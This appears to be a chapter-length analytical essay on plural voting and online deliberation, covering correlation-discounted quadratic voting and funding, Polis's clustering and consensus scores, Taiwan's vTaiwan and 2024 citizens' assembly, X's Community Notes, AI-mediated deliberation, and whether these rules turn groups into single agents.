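### Hidden and private ties

People will want to hide a tie that reduces their influence. If three of the six northerners backing the playground could pass as southerners, the playground's matching funds would rise from $0 to $24.

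In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl replied that people also have reasons to display their ties. A northerner who denies living in North gives up a say in its local decisions. He compared this to a property tax in which owners declare the value of their property and must sell to anyone willing to pay that price. A low value reduces the tax and a high one deters buyers, so together the two incentives encourage honesty. He also observed that white men rarely pretend to be Black women to benefit from affirmative action, because being a white man gives them more power than they would gain by pretending.

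Three months later, Weyl and colleagues wrote that it would be naive to expect these incentives to cancel out. A community might give its members secret tokens to use in its own decisions and tell them to hide the tokens everywhere else. They called such gaming one of the most important problems for future research, and suggested rewarding whistleblowers and having people vouch for one another's attendance at events. A state holding a vote could also require each citizen to show a token from a county and a town, so that nobody could hide all their local ties.

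Such measures make the record more complete and therefore more dangerous. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that officials or lenders could use it to deny services to disfavored groups, and others could use it to choose targets for attack. In his earlier essay, Weyl answered this kind of concern by saying that many calculations on a social network can run without any central body seeing all of it. The later paper adds cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement without revealing anything else. A voter could prove, without giving her name, that she is an adult citizen who hasn't yet voted.

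Proving that a voter has no undisclosed tie to another voter is harder. The paper suggests storing some records so that a missing one would leave a visible gap, but that works only for ties that somebody has recorded. The paper also leaves open how far privacy conflicts with discounting. It defends the system in general terms, on the grounds that it only has to be better than the alternatives, chiefly today's internet platforms, which already track people's relationships without giving them much control. This comparison is less persuasive for a city or country that could keep using ordinary ballots.

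### Which ties should count

Discounting agreement between similar people falls hardest on close communities. One of Buterin's readers worried that it would disadvantage people who care deeply about climate change and support every project that addresses it. Buterin granted that his rule puts strong preferences at a disadvantage, but said the climate projects would gain overall because their donors come from very different backgrounds. He also argued that close-knit groups still receive a smaller subsidy, and need it less because they can rely on social pressure or local taxes.

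That may be true of a rich suburb, but a community of recent immigrants may be just as close-knit because others exclude it, and have little money and few outside friends to donate. CO-QF could give its projects nothing. Weyl's principle of subsidiarity offers a partial answer, since it would leave the community in charge of its own affairs, but the community would still have little money to spend on them.

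The discount can also undo the protection that QV was meant to give minorities. In Posner and Weyl's version of the vote on same-sex marriage, opponents of the ban won by 40 votes to 24 because gay and lesbian voters cared so much. If a discount for their close ties halved the opponents' votes and left the supporters' votes unchanged, the ban would pass by 24 to 20. A discount for ties within the churches that supported the ban could restore the original result, so the outcome would depend on which ties the organizers had recorded.

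In the town with two neighborhoods, the match also depends on how the organizers group people. Suppose they group people by age instead of address. The playground's six donors are three parents in their thirties and three grandparents, while all the footbridge's donors are in their thirties. The playground now gets the $24 match and the footbridge gets nothing, although nobody has changed a donation.

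The Plurality Network, a volunteer group, built software that adjusts quadratic votes for each person's workplace and for their preferred political ideology in the game Civilization VI. The group describes this as a playful start and says that communities could use geography or shared investors instead.

Weyl hopes that people can agree on a method for deciding which divisions matter most. But even with an agreed formula, people could manipulate the result by changing the list of groups, as the switch from address to age shows. Gitcoin tried three ways of grouping its donors and chose among them on practical grounds, because one source of data covered too few people and another was too easy to cheat.

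## Finding agreement through online deliberation

Weyl and Tang want participants to help write the questions they vote on, because a ballot records opinions only on the questions it includes. Their main example is Polis, an open-source web application that Colin Megill and a few friends in Seattle began developing in 2012. Polis uses people's votes to identify who tends to agree with whom, so organizers don't have to supply the list of groups that some forms of correlation discounting require.

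### From statements to a map

A Polis conversation starts with an open question and usually a few statements from the organizers. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add short statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's. In MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), Tang says that preventing replies greatly reduces the motivation to troll.

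Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that the software records votes in a matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It enters agree as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

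With 100 statements, each person's row is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. To draw a map, the software reduces these to two by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which participants differ most and then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference. People who have cast few votes land near the middle, because averages fill most of their row. The software corrects for this by multiplying their distance from the center by

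√(C / Cₚ)

where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person p voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements therefore moves twice as far out. Small and colleagues call this correction somewhat ad hoc.

A method called k-means then assigns each person to the cluster with the nearest center. The software tries two, three, four and five clusters and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

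Current versions of Polis are also more likely to show people statements that have won agreement, that help to place people on the map, or that are new. A statement with no votes gets up to 81 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with many votes.

### Scoring agreement across clusters

For each statement, Polis estimates the probability that a member of a given cluster would agree with it:

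P = (A + 1) / (N + 2)

Here A is the number of people in the cluster who agreed, and N is the number who voted on the statement, including those who passed. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate ½ when nobody in the cluster has voted. Polis multiplies the estimates for all the clusters to get the statement's score, which it calls group-informed or group-aware consensus.

Suppose a town is discussing its main street, and 78 people in one cluster and 18 in another vote on two statements.

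| Statement | Agree in cluster 1 | Agree in cluster 2 | Share of all voters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the street to cars" | 75 of 78 | 3 of 18 | 81% | 76/80 × 4/20 = 0.19 |
| "Give delivery vans a place to stop" | 55 of 78 | 15 of 18 | 73% | 56/80 × 16/20 = 0.56 |

The first statement is more popular, but the second scores almost three times as high. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that one small cluster united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other cluster supports it unanimously. The score also depends on how the software draws the clusters. A statement with 80% support in every cluster scores about 0.64 if there are two clusters and about 0.33 if there are five.

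Bridging means ranking statements by how well they are received across groups that usually disagree, and it can be done in more than one way. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares Polis with Remesh, a platform that scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve a statement. If 60% of each group approves, Remesh's score is 0.60 and Polis's, without the added 1 and 2, is 0.36. If 30 people from each group approve, both scores are about 0.43. Remesh therefore gives the first pattern a higher score than the second, while Polis does the reverse.

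Blair and colleagues criticize both platforms mainly for sorting people into a single set of groups. People who agree about cars may disagree about taxes, and one set of clusters can miss this. They propose scoring each statement by taking every pair of people who approve it and adding up how often the two disagree on other statements. This method resembles Buterin's pairwise discount for donors and doesn't require clusters. On real voting data, its rankings held up much better than Polis's when many votes were missing.

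### The Sunflower movement and Uber

For more than three weeks in 2014, students and activists in Taiwan occupied government buildings to stop a trade agreement with China. They feared that the agreement, which President Ma Ying-jeou's government was trying to rush through, would give China too much influence over the economy. The protest, known as the Sunflower Movement, succeeded. Tang helped its members build their internal communications network.

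Afterwards the government asked the protesters for help. According to Participedia, the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon organized by g0v (pronounced "gov zero") in December 2014 and requested a platform on which the whole nation could discuss policy. g0v is a community of programmers and activists that had already built better versions of government websites. Its volunteers created vTaiwan, a process in which the public learns about an issue, discusses it on Polis, and then sends its conclusions to a face-to-face meeting of officials, experts and interested groups.

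vTaiwan took up Uber in 2015. The organizers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook for a wider range of people. Small and colleagues report that nearly 2,000 took part and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. After moderators had removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive ones, 98 statements and 1,238 sufficiently active participants remained.

Participants formed two clusters, one for Uber and one against. MIT Technology Review reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one. The main direction on the map separated these camps and accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second direction, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for only 6.2%, partly because most people in both camps wanted some regulation. The two sides disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough, but agreed that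 drivers should carry liability insurance.

The consultation produced seven statements with nearly universal support. These included calls to register private passenger vehicles and to let drivers work with several fleets and platforms. Tang brought the statements to talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted new regulations along similar lines.

vTaiwan had found principles that both sides could support, but the government and Uber still disagreed about who could legally drive. In December 2016, according to Fortune (2016), the cabinet planned to raise the maximum fine for operators like Uber from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, and Uber complained of a rushed decision "taken without consultation". Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017) reported that fines had passed $10 million by February, when the company announced it would stop operating. Uber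 returned that April after talks it called constructive, according to Toh's *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension* (2017).

### Bills, petitions and a change of government

In March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to discuss online alcohol sales, an issue that had deadlocked regulators, merchants and child-safety groups for years. They recommended limiting sales to a few platforms, requiring credit cards, and having buyers collect their purchases at convenience stores. The government put these ideas into a draft bill within weeks. Then a new administration took office, withdrew every pending bill and never revived this one.

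In 2018 vTaiwan's website listed 26 cases, 80% of which had led to "decisive government action". *Plurality*, as excerpted in Kramer's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, counts 28 issues and says that 80% led to "legislative action". The second claim is stronger, because a case can affect government without changing the law, as the alcohol bill shows.

By 2018 nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million residents were on Join, a government platform, compared with the 200,000 who had ever taken part in vTaiwan. When a Join petition gets more than 5,000 signatures, any agency that has agreed to participate must answer it point by point. More than 10,000 people voted in a discussion of a proposal to cane drunk drivers, sex offenders and child abusers. The statements with broad support were about preventing these crimes, and officials began considering alcohol locks for cars.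 MIT Technology Review suggests that participants had realized that whether to cane offenders was the wrong question.

### The 2024 assembly

The best-known recent case used Stanford University's deliberation platform rather than Polis. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held this online assembly on March 23, 2024. According to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, officials sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 valid responses. From the respondents, they selected people to match the population by age, gender and region. At the assembly, 447 people met in 44 small groups, put questions to experts, and answered a survey before and after.

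Tang, then a minister, describes the event as a response to fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. In Tang's account, over 85% of the members were happy with a package of policies and the rest could live with it. The package became law two months later, and deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025.

The official record supports only part of this story. The assembly's topic was how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", and none of the survey results in the ministry's report concerns advertising. Before the assembly, about 90% of members already wanted heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI, so there was little disagreement to overcome. Afterwards, 85.5% wanted them. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points to 55.6%, the largest drop that the ministry reported.

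The timing also differs. Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) reported that the cabinet approved an anti-fraud package on May 9, less than two months after the assembly. But according to Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments*, the legislature passed the resulting act on July 12, and it took effect on July 31. The ministry says only that the public's views corresponded to the draft.

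The act requires platforms to verify advertisers. Shan (2024), in *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*, reports that platforms can be fined up to NT$25 million for failing to remove a fraudulent advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice. The act built on an earlier rule, described by Taipei Times (2023), that required platforms to take down illegal investment advertisements.

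The assembly may have given the government confidence to act, but there is no good evidence that it determined what the law contained. The fall in scams, if Tang's figure is right, is evidence for the law more than for the assembly. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs was still warning of rapidly evolving AI fraud. It reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan since March 2024, but this doesn't show how many people saw the ads that remained.

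### Community Notes

Weyl and Tang's book calls Community Notes the largest-scale attempt at bridging. On the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter.

Its basic model predicts how user u will rate note n:

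rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The first term, μ, is the average of all ratings, and iᵤ measures how generously this user rates in general. The model learns fᵤ and fₙ, the positions of the user and the note on a line, from patterns in the ratings. This line often resembles the left-right political divide. The last term is positive if the user and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's general helpfulness, and a note ordinarily needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

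Suppose that ratings run from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful) and average 0.4, that all users are equally generous, and that each user is at either +1 or −1 on the line. The table leaves out the penalties that the real model uses to keep its estimates small.

| Note | Average rating from users at +1 | Average rating from users at −1 | fₙ | iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |
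| Bridging | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |

If 90% of the partisan note's raters were at +1, 90% of raters would call it helpful, but its iₙ would still be 0.10. A large group therefore can't get a note published just by outnumbering the other raters.

The notes that appear are mostly accurate, at least on the topics researchers have checked. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. The two sides can also agree on notes that flag one side more often than the other. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found that notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

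A bigger problem is that notes appear late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a post gets about 46% fewer reposts once a note is attached, but only about 12% fewer over its whole life. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting happens before the note appears.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) examined 1.76 million notes and found that X had published fewer than 10%. Many of the rest were poor or unnecessary, but not all. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about American elections for which users had proposed accurate notes, and found that X had not shown the notes to everyone in 74% of cases. Bridging makes this likely, because a correct note on a bitterly disputed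 subject may never get support from both sides. In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes as well, which could make more notes available sooner, but people still have to rate them.

### Feeds that reward bridging

Community Notes adds corrections to a feed designed mainly to hold people's attention. In *Prosocial Media* (2025), Weyl, Tang and four coauthors proposed changing the feed itself. Each post would carry a label naming the communities in which it is "bridging" (it appeals across the community's internal divisions) or "balancing" (it fairly represents one of the community's factions). A churchgoer might see that a post about immigration had won support from both conservative and liberal members of the church.

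Communities and individuals would pay subscriptions to give more weight to the content they value, and part of the money would go to the people who make that content. Advertisers could also pay to reach communities that consent, and subsidies would help groups too poor or too new to pay. Unlike the ranking formulas, the proposal addresses the fact that platforms earn money from attention. But communities that can pay would also have more influence over what their members see. The paper doesn't test the design.

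### AI mediators

Polis selects among statements that people have written, so it can't find a compromise that nobody has written down, but an AI system can draft one. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes a process that picks the responses with the highest minimum agreement across demographic groups and uses AI to turn them into a draft policy.

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the most thorough test in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings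 using a voting rule and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticize the statement, and the system revises it.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements gave dissenters more weight than their share of the group. But the human mediators had no professional training, and nobody had to act on the statements, so it is unclear how long the agreement would last if money or jobs depended on it.

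Tang (2026) also argues in *AI Referees Can Help* that public AI referees could shift online debates from whose side people are on to what is actually happening.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Participants vote on Polis without giving reasons. A passenger, a taxi driver and an Uber driver might all press "agree" on compulsory insurance for Uber drivers. The passenger may want to be compensated after a crash, the taxi driver may want competitors to bear the same costs, and the Uber driver may want protection against being sued. Similarly, List and Pettit's three employees all opposed giving up a pay rise, although each rejected a different premise.

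The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people can agree to protect endangered species even when some believe that humans have duties to nature and others hope to find new medicines. He thought judges should often settle cases this way because it saves time, lets people with different deep beliefs live together, and avoids telling the losing side that its whole philosophy is wrong.

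In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described a more demanding kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. Citizens with different religions and philosophies could support the same constitution over generations by accepting common principles of justice, each for moral reasons that come from their own beliefs. A Catholic and an atheist might both defend freedom of conscience, the Catholic because faith must be free and the atheist because individuals should direct their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side would abandon if it became strong enough to win.

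Most agreements on Polis are closer to Sunstein's idea, since they concern particular measures. A Rawlsian consensus and a truce would produce the same voting score, but the truce would be more likely to collapse when the balance of power changed.

Agreements without shared reasons also give little guidance in new cases. Suppose insurers offer a cheap policy for people who drive only a few hours a week. The passenger and the Uber driver may welcome it, while the taxi driver objects that it brings back the unfair advantage. They have to deliberate again because they never agreed on what the insurance was for. Repeating the deliberation is reasonable when the alternative is a dispute over first principles that nobody expects to settle.

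### Who takes part, and who listens

People who choose to join an online consultation are seldom typical of the public. According to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, most vTaiwan participants were between 20 and 40 and had more education and digital skill than average. Participation can also be low. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted in vTaiwan's 2024 consultation on AI regulation and 44 came to the follow-up workshop.

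Polis's defenders can answer that its score doesn't depend on the size of each cluster. If taxi drivers make up 10% of participants instead of 30%, their opposition still lowers a statement's score, as long as they form their own cluster. But people who never join don't affect the score.

Random selection is a better but incomplete remedy. Fewer than 1% of the text messages for the 2024 assembly led to a valid response. About 88% of the members had a college or graduate degree, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, although officials had aimed for 54%. Tang calls the members "statistically the same as the wider polity", which was roughly true of their age, gender and region but not of their education.

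Officials are also free to ignore what participants say. Jason Hsu, who helped create vTaiwan and later became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth". C.L. Kao, a cofounder of g0v, warned of "openwashing", in which a government consults people only to look open. Kao thought the government should have used vTaiwan for disputes that mattered to more people, such as pension reform. vTaiwan has since lost its government partnership and, according to Doughnut Economics Action Lab's *Taiwan’s digital and participatory democracy*, relies entirely on volunteers.

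These two complaints conflict, because if participants don't represent the public, they have no right to bind an elected legislature. Join's requirement that officials answer point by point is a sensible compromise, because it leaves the decision with them but makes them explain it. Stronger powers would be easier to justify for an assembly chosen by lot, if it were more representative than the one in 2024.

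### Easy agreement

One of the seven statements from the Uber consultation was that the government "should set up a fair regulatory regime". Almost everyone would agree with that, but the two sides disagreed about what would be fair. After the 2024 assembly, 85% of members agreed that platforms should have primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, although the two statements seem to conflict.

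A ranking that rewards broad support tends to favor vague statements, and it can also favor trivial ones, since people seldom fight over things they don't care about. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) therefore treats an issue's importance as critical to whether consensus on it is meaningful. Polis records only whether people agree. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them. Quadratic voting could also let participants show what matters to them if organizers used it to rank the statements that Polis finds.

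Some of the agreements in Taiwan were more substantial, such as compulsory insurance, which costs money, and registration, which officials can enforce. The caning discussion is harder to judge. Participants may have found a better way to reduce crime, or the ranking may have favored prevention because nobody opposed it, leaving people who wanted harsher punishment as dissatisfied as before.

Weyl and Tang reply that bridging can also create useful conflict. Polis shows people who else shares their views, including unexpected allies, and these groups can then organize. A consensus statement may also attract opponents from both camps, creating a new division that cuts across the old one. This fits their hope that societies can regenerate diversity, but they present it as a possibility, not something that happened in Taiwan.

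### Who frames the question

Organizers choose the topic, write the first statements and decide which later ones to remove. In the Uber consultation, moderators and the organizers' other filters removed about half of the statements. Early statements also have an advantage because more people see them. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis depends on "benevolent moderators" and that a leading question such as "Should we ban all guns?" is unsuitable.

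Tang's answer is to start from facts. Tang recalls that in the Uber case the organizers avoided labels such as "sharing economy" and "exploitative economy". They instead described an app that lets someone with an ordinary driver's license, but not a professional one, meet strangers on the way to work, pick them up and charge them.

This is more neutral than either label, but it still frames the issue. "On the way to work" suggests carpooling, but for many Uber drivers, driving was their job. Taipei Times (2016) quotes an official who described the same activity as "providing an unlicensed taxi service". Participants can challenge a description like Tang's by adding statements, which they couldn't do in an ordinary poll. But they can't easily change the topic, and the government decided that vTaiwan would discuss Uber and not pensions.

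## Whether these rules turn a group into a single agent

Weyl designed quadratic voting (QV) to pursue the kind of objective that he and Tang later refused to give a society. Lalley and Weyl say the rule is a way to "maximize utilitarian efficiency", which means choosing the option with the largest total utility. They grant that other objectives are possible and say they use this one because economists have studied it most. Plurality criticizes Technocracy for imagining a "unified agent" with unbiased answers to every social problem. A group that always chose the option with the largest total utility would look much like such an agent from outside.

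RadicalxChange has renamed quadratic voting (QV) "Plural Voting" and describes it as helping groups find common ground among competing preferences, but the arithmetic is the same. Whether QV gives a group one set of goals depends largely on how people pay for their votes.

### Three voters and an empty lot

Suppose three voters must decide what to build on an empty lot. The table shows how much utility each would get from three options.

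| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 14 |

Lalley and Weyl's proof covers choices between two options, so the group compares the options in pairs. Assume that everyone casts one vote for each unit of utility at stake. Between A and B, voter 1 casts 4 votes for A, voter 2 casts 10 for B, and voter 3 casts 7 for A, so A wins by 11 to 10.

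Suppose instead that each voter gets 100 credits for each pair and can't save them or move them to another pair. Everyone spends all 100 on the option they prefer, which buys 10 votes.

| Choice | Votes in proportion to stakes | A separate budget for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A wins, 11 to 10 | A wins, 20 to 10 |
| B or C | B wins, 12 to 10 | B wins, 20 to 10 |
| A or C | A wins, 10 to 7 | C wins, 20 to 10 |

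When votes match stakes, the group ranks A above B by a margin of 1 and B above C by a margin of 2. Each margin is the difference between two totals, so the two add up to A's margin of 3 over C. Ranking options by their totals can't produce a cycle, however many options there are.

With separate budgets, quadratic voting becomes majority rule. Voter 3 gains only 3 units if C replaces A, but that gain counts as much as voter 1's loss of 10. The group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

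Plurality credits the economist Amartya Sen with observing that the problems in Arrow's theorem disappear once a rule accounts for how strongly people feel. That is true here when people's votes match their stakes, but the cycle returns if a ballot designed to record intensity fails to do so.

In a large electorate, the number of votes people cast per unit of stake varies, even when they pay with money. Lalley and Weyl's results imply that if the electorate becomes 16 times larger, a typical voter buys about half as many votes when opinion is evenly balanced, but only a sixteenth as many when one side is clearly ahead. Margins from different elections therefore can't be added or compared. The winners should still form a consistent ranking, except in the rare elections that an extremist overturns.

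### One budget for several questions

Most real uses of voice credits fall between these two cases. Suppose a single ballot contains all three pairs, and each voter has 100 credits to divide among them. A voter who thinks an extra vote is equally likely to matter on each pair does best by casting

10 × stake / √(sum of the squares of all the voter's stakes)

votes on each. Voter 1, with stakes of 4, 6 and 10, casts about 3.2, 4.9 and 8.1. The group again ranks the options A, B, C. There can be no cycle, because each voter's votes are utility differences multiplied by a single number. The group acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, the form that Harsanyi's theorem requires.

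But the weights hold only for a particular ballot. Suppose the organizers add a question about parking. Voter 1 has 12 units at stake in it, and the others don't care. Voter 1 moves credits to parking and has fewer left for the lot.

| Choice | Without the parking question | With the parking question |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A wins, 8.8 to 8.1 | B wins, 8.1 to 7.9 |
| B or C | B wins, 9.7 to 8.0 | B wins, 8.4 to 8.0 |
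| A or C | A wins, 8.1 to 5.6 | A wins, 5.8 to 5.6 |

The group now ranks the options B, A, C, although nobody has changed their mind about the lot. The group's goals are consistent within each ballot but not across ballots.

Letting people save credits would make the weights more stable. Plurality notes that players in Civilization VI can keep their voting currency for a later congress or spend it on other things. They compare the value of each vote with what a saved unit would be worth to them later. If that value stays the same, so does the player's weight. Making credits more like money brings QV closer to giving the group a single objective, but it also brings back the influence of wealth.

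### When it matters who agrees with whom

Correlation discounting moves a group further from having a single objective. Weyl wants support from different groups to count for more "even when holding fixed any profile of individual degrees of assent". No weighted sum of utilities can do this, because each person's gain adds the same amount to the sum regardless of who else gains.

Suppose Ida and Joe live in the north of a town, and Kim and Lou live in the south. Each of four projects has two supporters, who each spend 4 credits on it. The table compares plain QV with the version that Miller and colleagues suggest, which takes the square root of what their funding rule, CO-QF, would pay.

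| Project | Supporters | Plain QV | With the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Ida and Joe | 4 | 2.8 |
| Pool | Kim and Lou | 4 | 2.8 |
| Bridge | Ida and Kim | 4 | 4 |
| Clinic | Joe and Lou | 4 | 4 |

No set of fixed weights could produce the discounted scores. The bridge beats the library, and the only difference is that Kim supports the bridge while Joe supports the library, so Kim would need more weight than Joe. But the clinic beats the pool, and the only difference is that Joe supports the clinic while Kim supports the pool, so Joe would need more weight than Kim.

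The discount can also create cycles where plain QV has none. Suppose voters 1 and 2 are neighbors, voter 3 lives elsewhere, and all three vote in proportion to their stakes.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Under plain QV, A beats B by 10 to 8, B beats C by 10 to 8, and A beats C by 20 to 16. The discount doesn't affect the choice between A and B, or between B and C, because only one of the neighbors has a stake in each. But both neighbors prefer A to C, so the discount reduces their 20 votes to about 14, and C wins by 16 to 14. The group could avoid the cycle by scoring all three options on one ballot, but its pairwise choices would still be inconsistent.

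These results don't settle whether the group has a single objective, because there are two ways to understand the discount.

The discount may correct a bias in the rule without changing its objective. Miller and colleagues judge CO-QF by the same standard as plain QF, the sum of everyone's personal benefits minus the cost. Ideally they would know how much people care about one another, but nobody can measure that directly, so they use group membership as a rough guide. Weyl's argument about shared errors also fits a single objective, since a detective with only one question to answer would still give less weight to witnesses who had compared their stories.

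Or agreement between unlike groups may be good in itself, perhaps because it creates alliances that cut across old divisions. The group then has an aim beyond its members' separate gains, and it may reject something they would all prefer. A coin toss between the library and the pool gives each of the four residents an even chance of getting a project they support, and so does a toss between the bridge and the clinic. If the planners improve the library and the pool slightly, so that supporters would spend 5 credits on them instead of 4, all four residents should prefer the first toss. But a group that went by the average discounted score would still choose the toss between the bridge and the clinic, by 4 to 3.2.

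Miller and colleagues suggest that a community might prefer a different welfare guarantee that suits its circumstances. Their suggestion allows either view, but a community would have to choose one before it could tell whether the discount was working.

### Budgets and agreements

In ideal conditions, quadratic funding (QF) also maximizes total welfare, one project at a time. But Miller and colleagues use a model in which more funding for a project never makes anyone worse off. Suppose 100 residents give $1 each to a campaign for a new bypass, and another 100 give $1 each to a campaign against it. With full matching, each campaign receives $10,000.

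An individual who funded campaigns both for and against the bypass would seem confused. But the town has only funded the debate, much as some countries subsidize rival parties, and hasn't decided anything about the bypass itself. Quadratic funding produces a budget without forming a collective view on the questions the budget touches. With a limited matching pool, the budget may not even maximize total welfare.

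Online deliberation produces agreement on one statement at a time, so a group can fall into the discursive dilemma, in which it accepts an inconsistent set of statements even though each member's views are consistent. Very broad support protects against this, as a high voting threshold does, but it leaves most disputed questions open. Ruling out the dilemma for the seven statements from Taiwan's Uber consultation would require more than six sevenths of the same voters (about 86%) to accept each one.

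Even then, the consultation didn't determine which statement should take priority if two of them conflicted in practice. For example, an insurance requirement might cost so much that few drivers could work for several platforms. A group agent would need some way to make that trade-off, but in Taiwan the government made it.

### Who makes the plans

A group agent must also be able to form plans and carry them out. Plurality acknowledges that voting settles only "decisions already posed by other social processes". Colorado's legislators ranked bills, but committee chairs and party leaders turned the ranking into a budget. In a QF round, each project team makes its own plan, and the formula doesn't coordinate these plans. None of these rules gives a group a way to divide up work or change course when something fails.

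The organization that runs a rule can do both, and it may have goals of its own. Miller and colleagues found that Gitcoin's volunteer round managers judged CO-QF by how well it divided money and how well it kept people involved. One manager said a core purpose of the rounds was community building, not the best use of capital. Another said CO-QF was "deterring the overall growth". Such complaints led the designers to let managers choose the formula. The platform's interest in growing therefore influenced which formula divided the money, although donors had never voted on whether Gitcoin should grow.

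Gitcoin also has an interest in continuing to exist. Its proposal to invest part of the matching pool is sensible management and also the kind of behavior that counts as evidence in the test of self-preservation.

The project that produced the *Plurality* book is a harder case because the contributors were also the voters. *Plurality* explains that contributors earned a community currency, which they used to vote and to decide which tasks mattered most. Those priorities then determined how much recognition people received for completing each task. This loop could favor people who agreed with earlier priorities and keep the group's goals in place after its first members had left. The project has a strong safeguard, however, because the text is in the public domain and anyone who dislikes the direction can copy it and start another version.

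Correlation discounting makes it harder for a winning bloc to preserve its goals. Suppose Ida and Kim, who supported the bridge, keep voting together until the organizers treat them as members of one group. Their next joint project will score 2.8 instead of 4. A majority that kept voting together would therefore lose influence, which fits Weyl's requirement that groups stay free to evolve. But the discount does not limit the people who keep the list of groups.

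The table sums up how each rule does on the three tests.

| Rule | Are the group's goals consistent? | Can it plan and act? | Does it preserve its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QV with money or stable, savable credits | Mostly, if people vote independently | No | No |
| QV with one budget per ballot | On each ballot, but not between ballots | No | No |
| QV with correlation discounting | Not in general | No | It weakens lasting blocs |
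| QF | At best, one project at a time | Only through separate project teams | No, but the platform may |
| Polis and other bridging methods | Only where agreement is very broad | No | No, but the organizers may |

QV paid for with money comes closest to giving a group a single set of goals, but it gives the group no means of acting on them. None of the rules creates a group agent by itself, though a company or legislature that is already an agent can adopt one and remain an agent. Weyl and Tang's claim therefore holds for the rules but is less certain for the institutions around them, since somebody has to choose the questions, keep the records and spend the money.

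### What disunity costs

With separate budgets for each pair, whoever sets the order of votes on the empty lot can get any of the three options. If that person wants C, the group ends up with a total utility of 14 instead of 17.

A group with unstable goals also finds it hard to make promises. Suppose a builder would charge less for A if the group committed to ten years of maintenance. The builder knows that a question about parking could switch next year's vote to B, and so charges the full price.

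Responsibility becomes unclear too. If an auditor asks why public money paid for both bypass campaigns, each donor can say they gave only a dollar. The sponsor can point to the donors, and the platform to the formula. A council that approved the same budget by an ordinary vote would have to defend it.

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws on the economist Robin Hanson to argue that organizations tend to rot as the boundaries between their parts break down, and that letting every part weigh in on every decision speeds this up. Ngo suggests giving each part a clear area of responsibility, which is close to Weyl's principle of subsidiarity. He also suggests reorganizing occasionally, but admits that the parts may not trust a reorganization imposed from above. A reader replied that parts with no say will find ways around the boundaries, and that including them may lead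 to better compromises.

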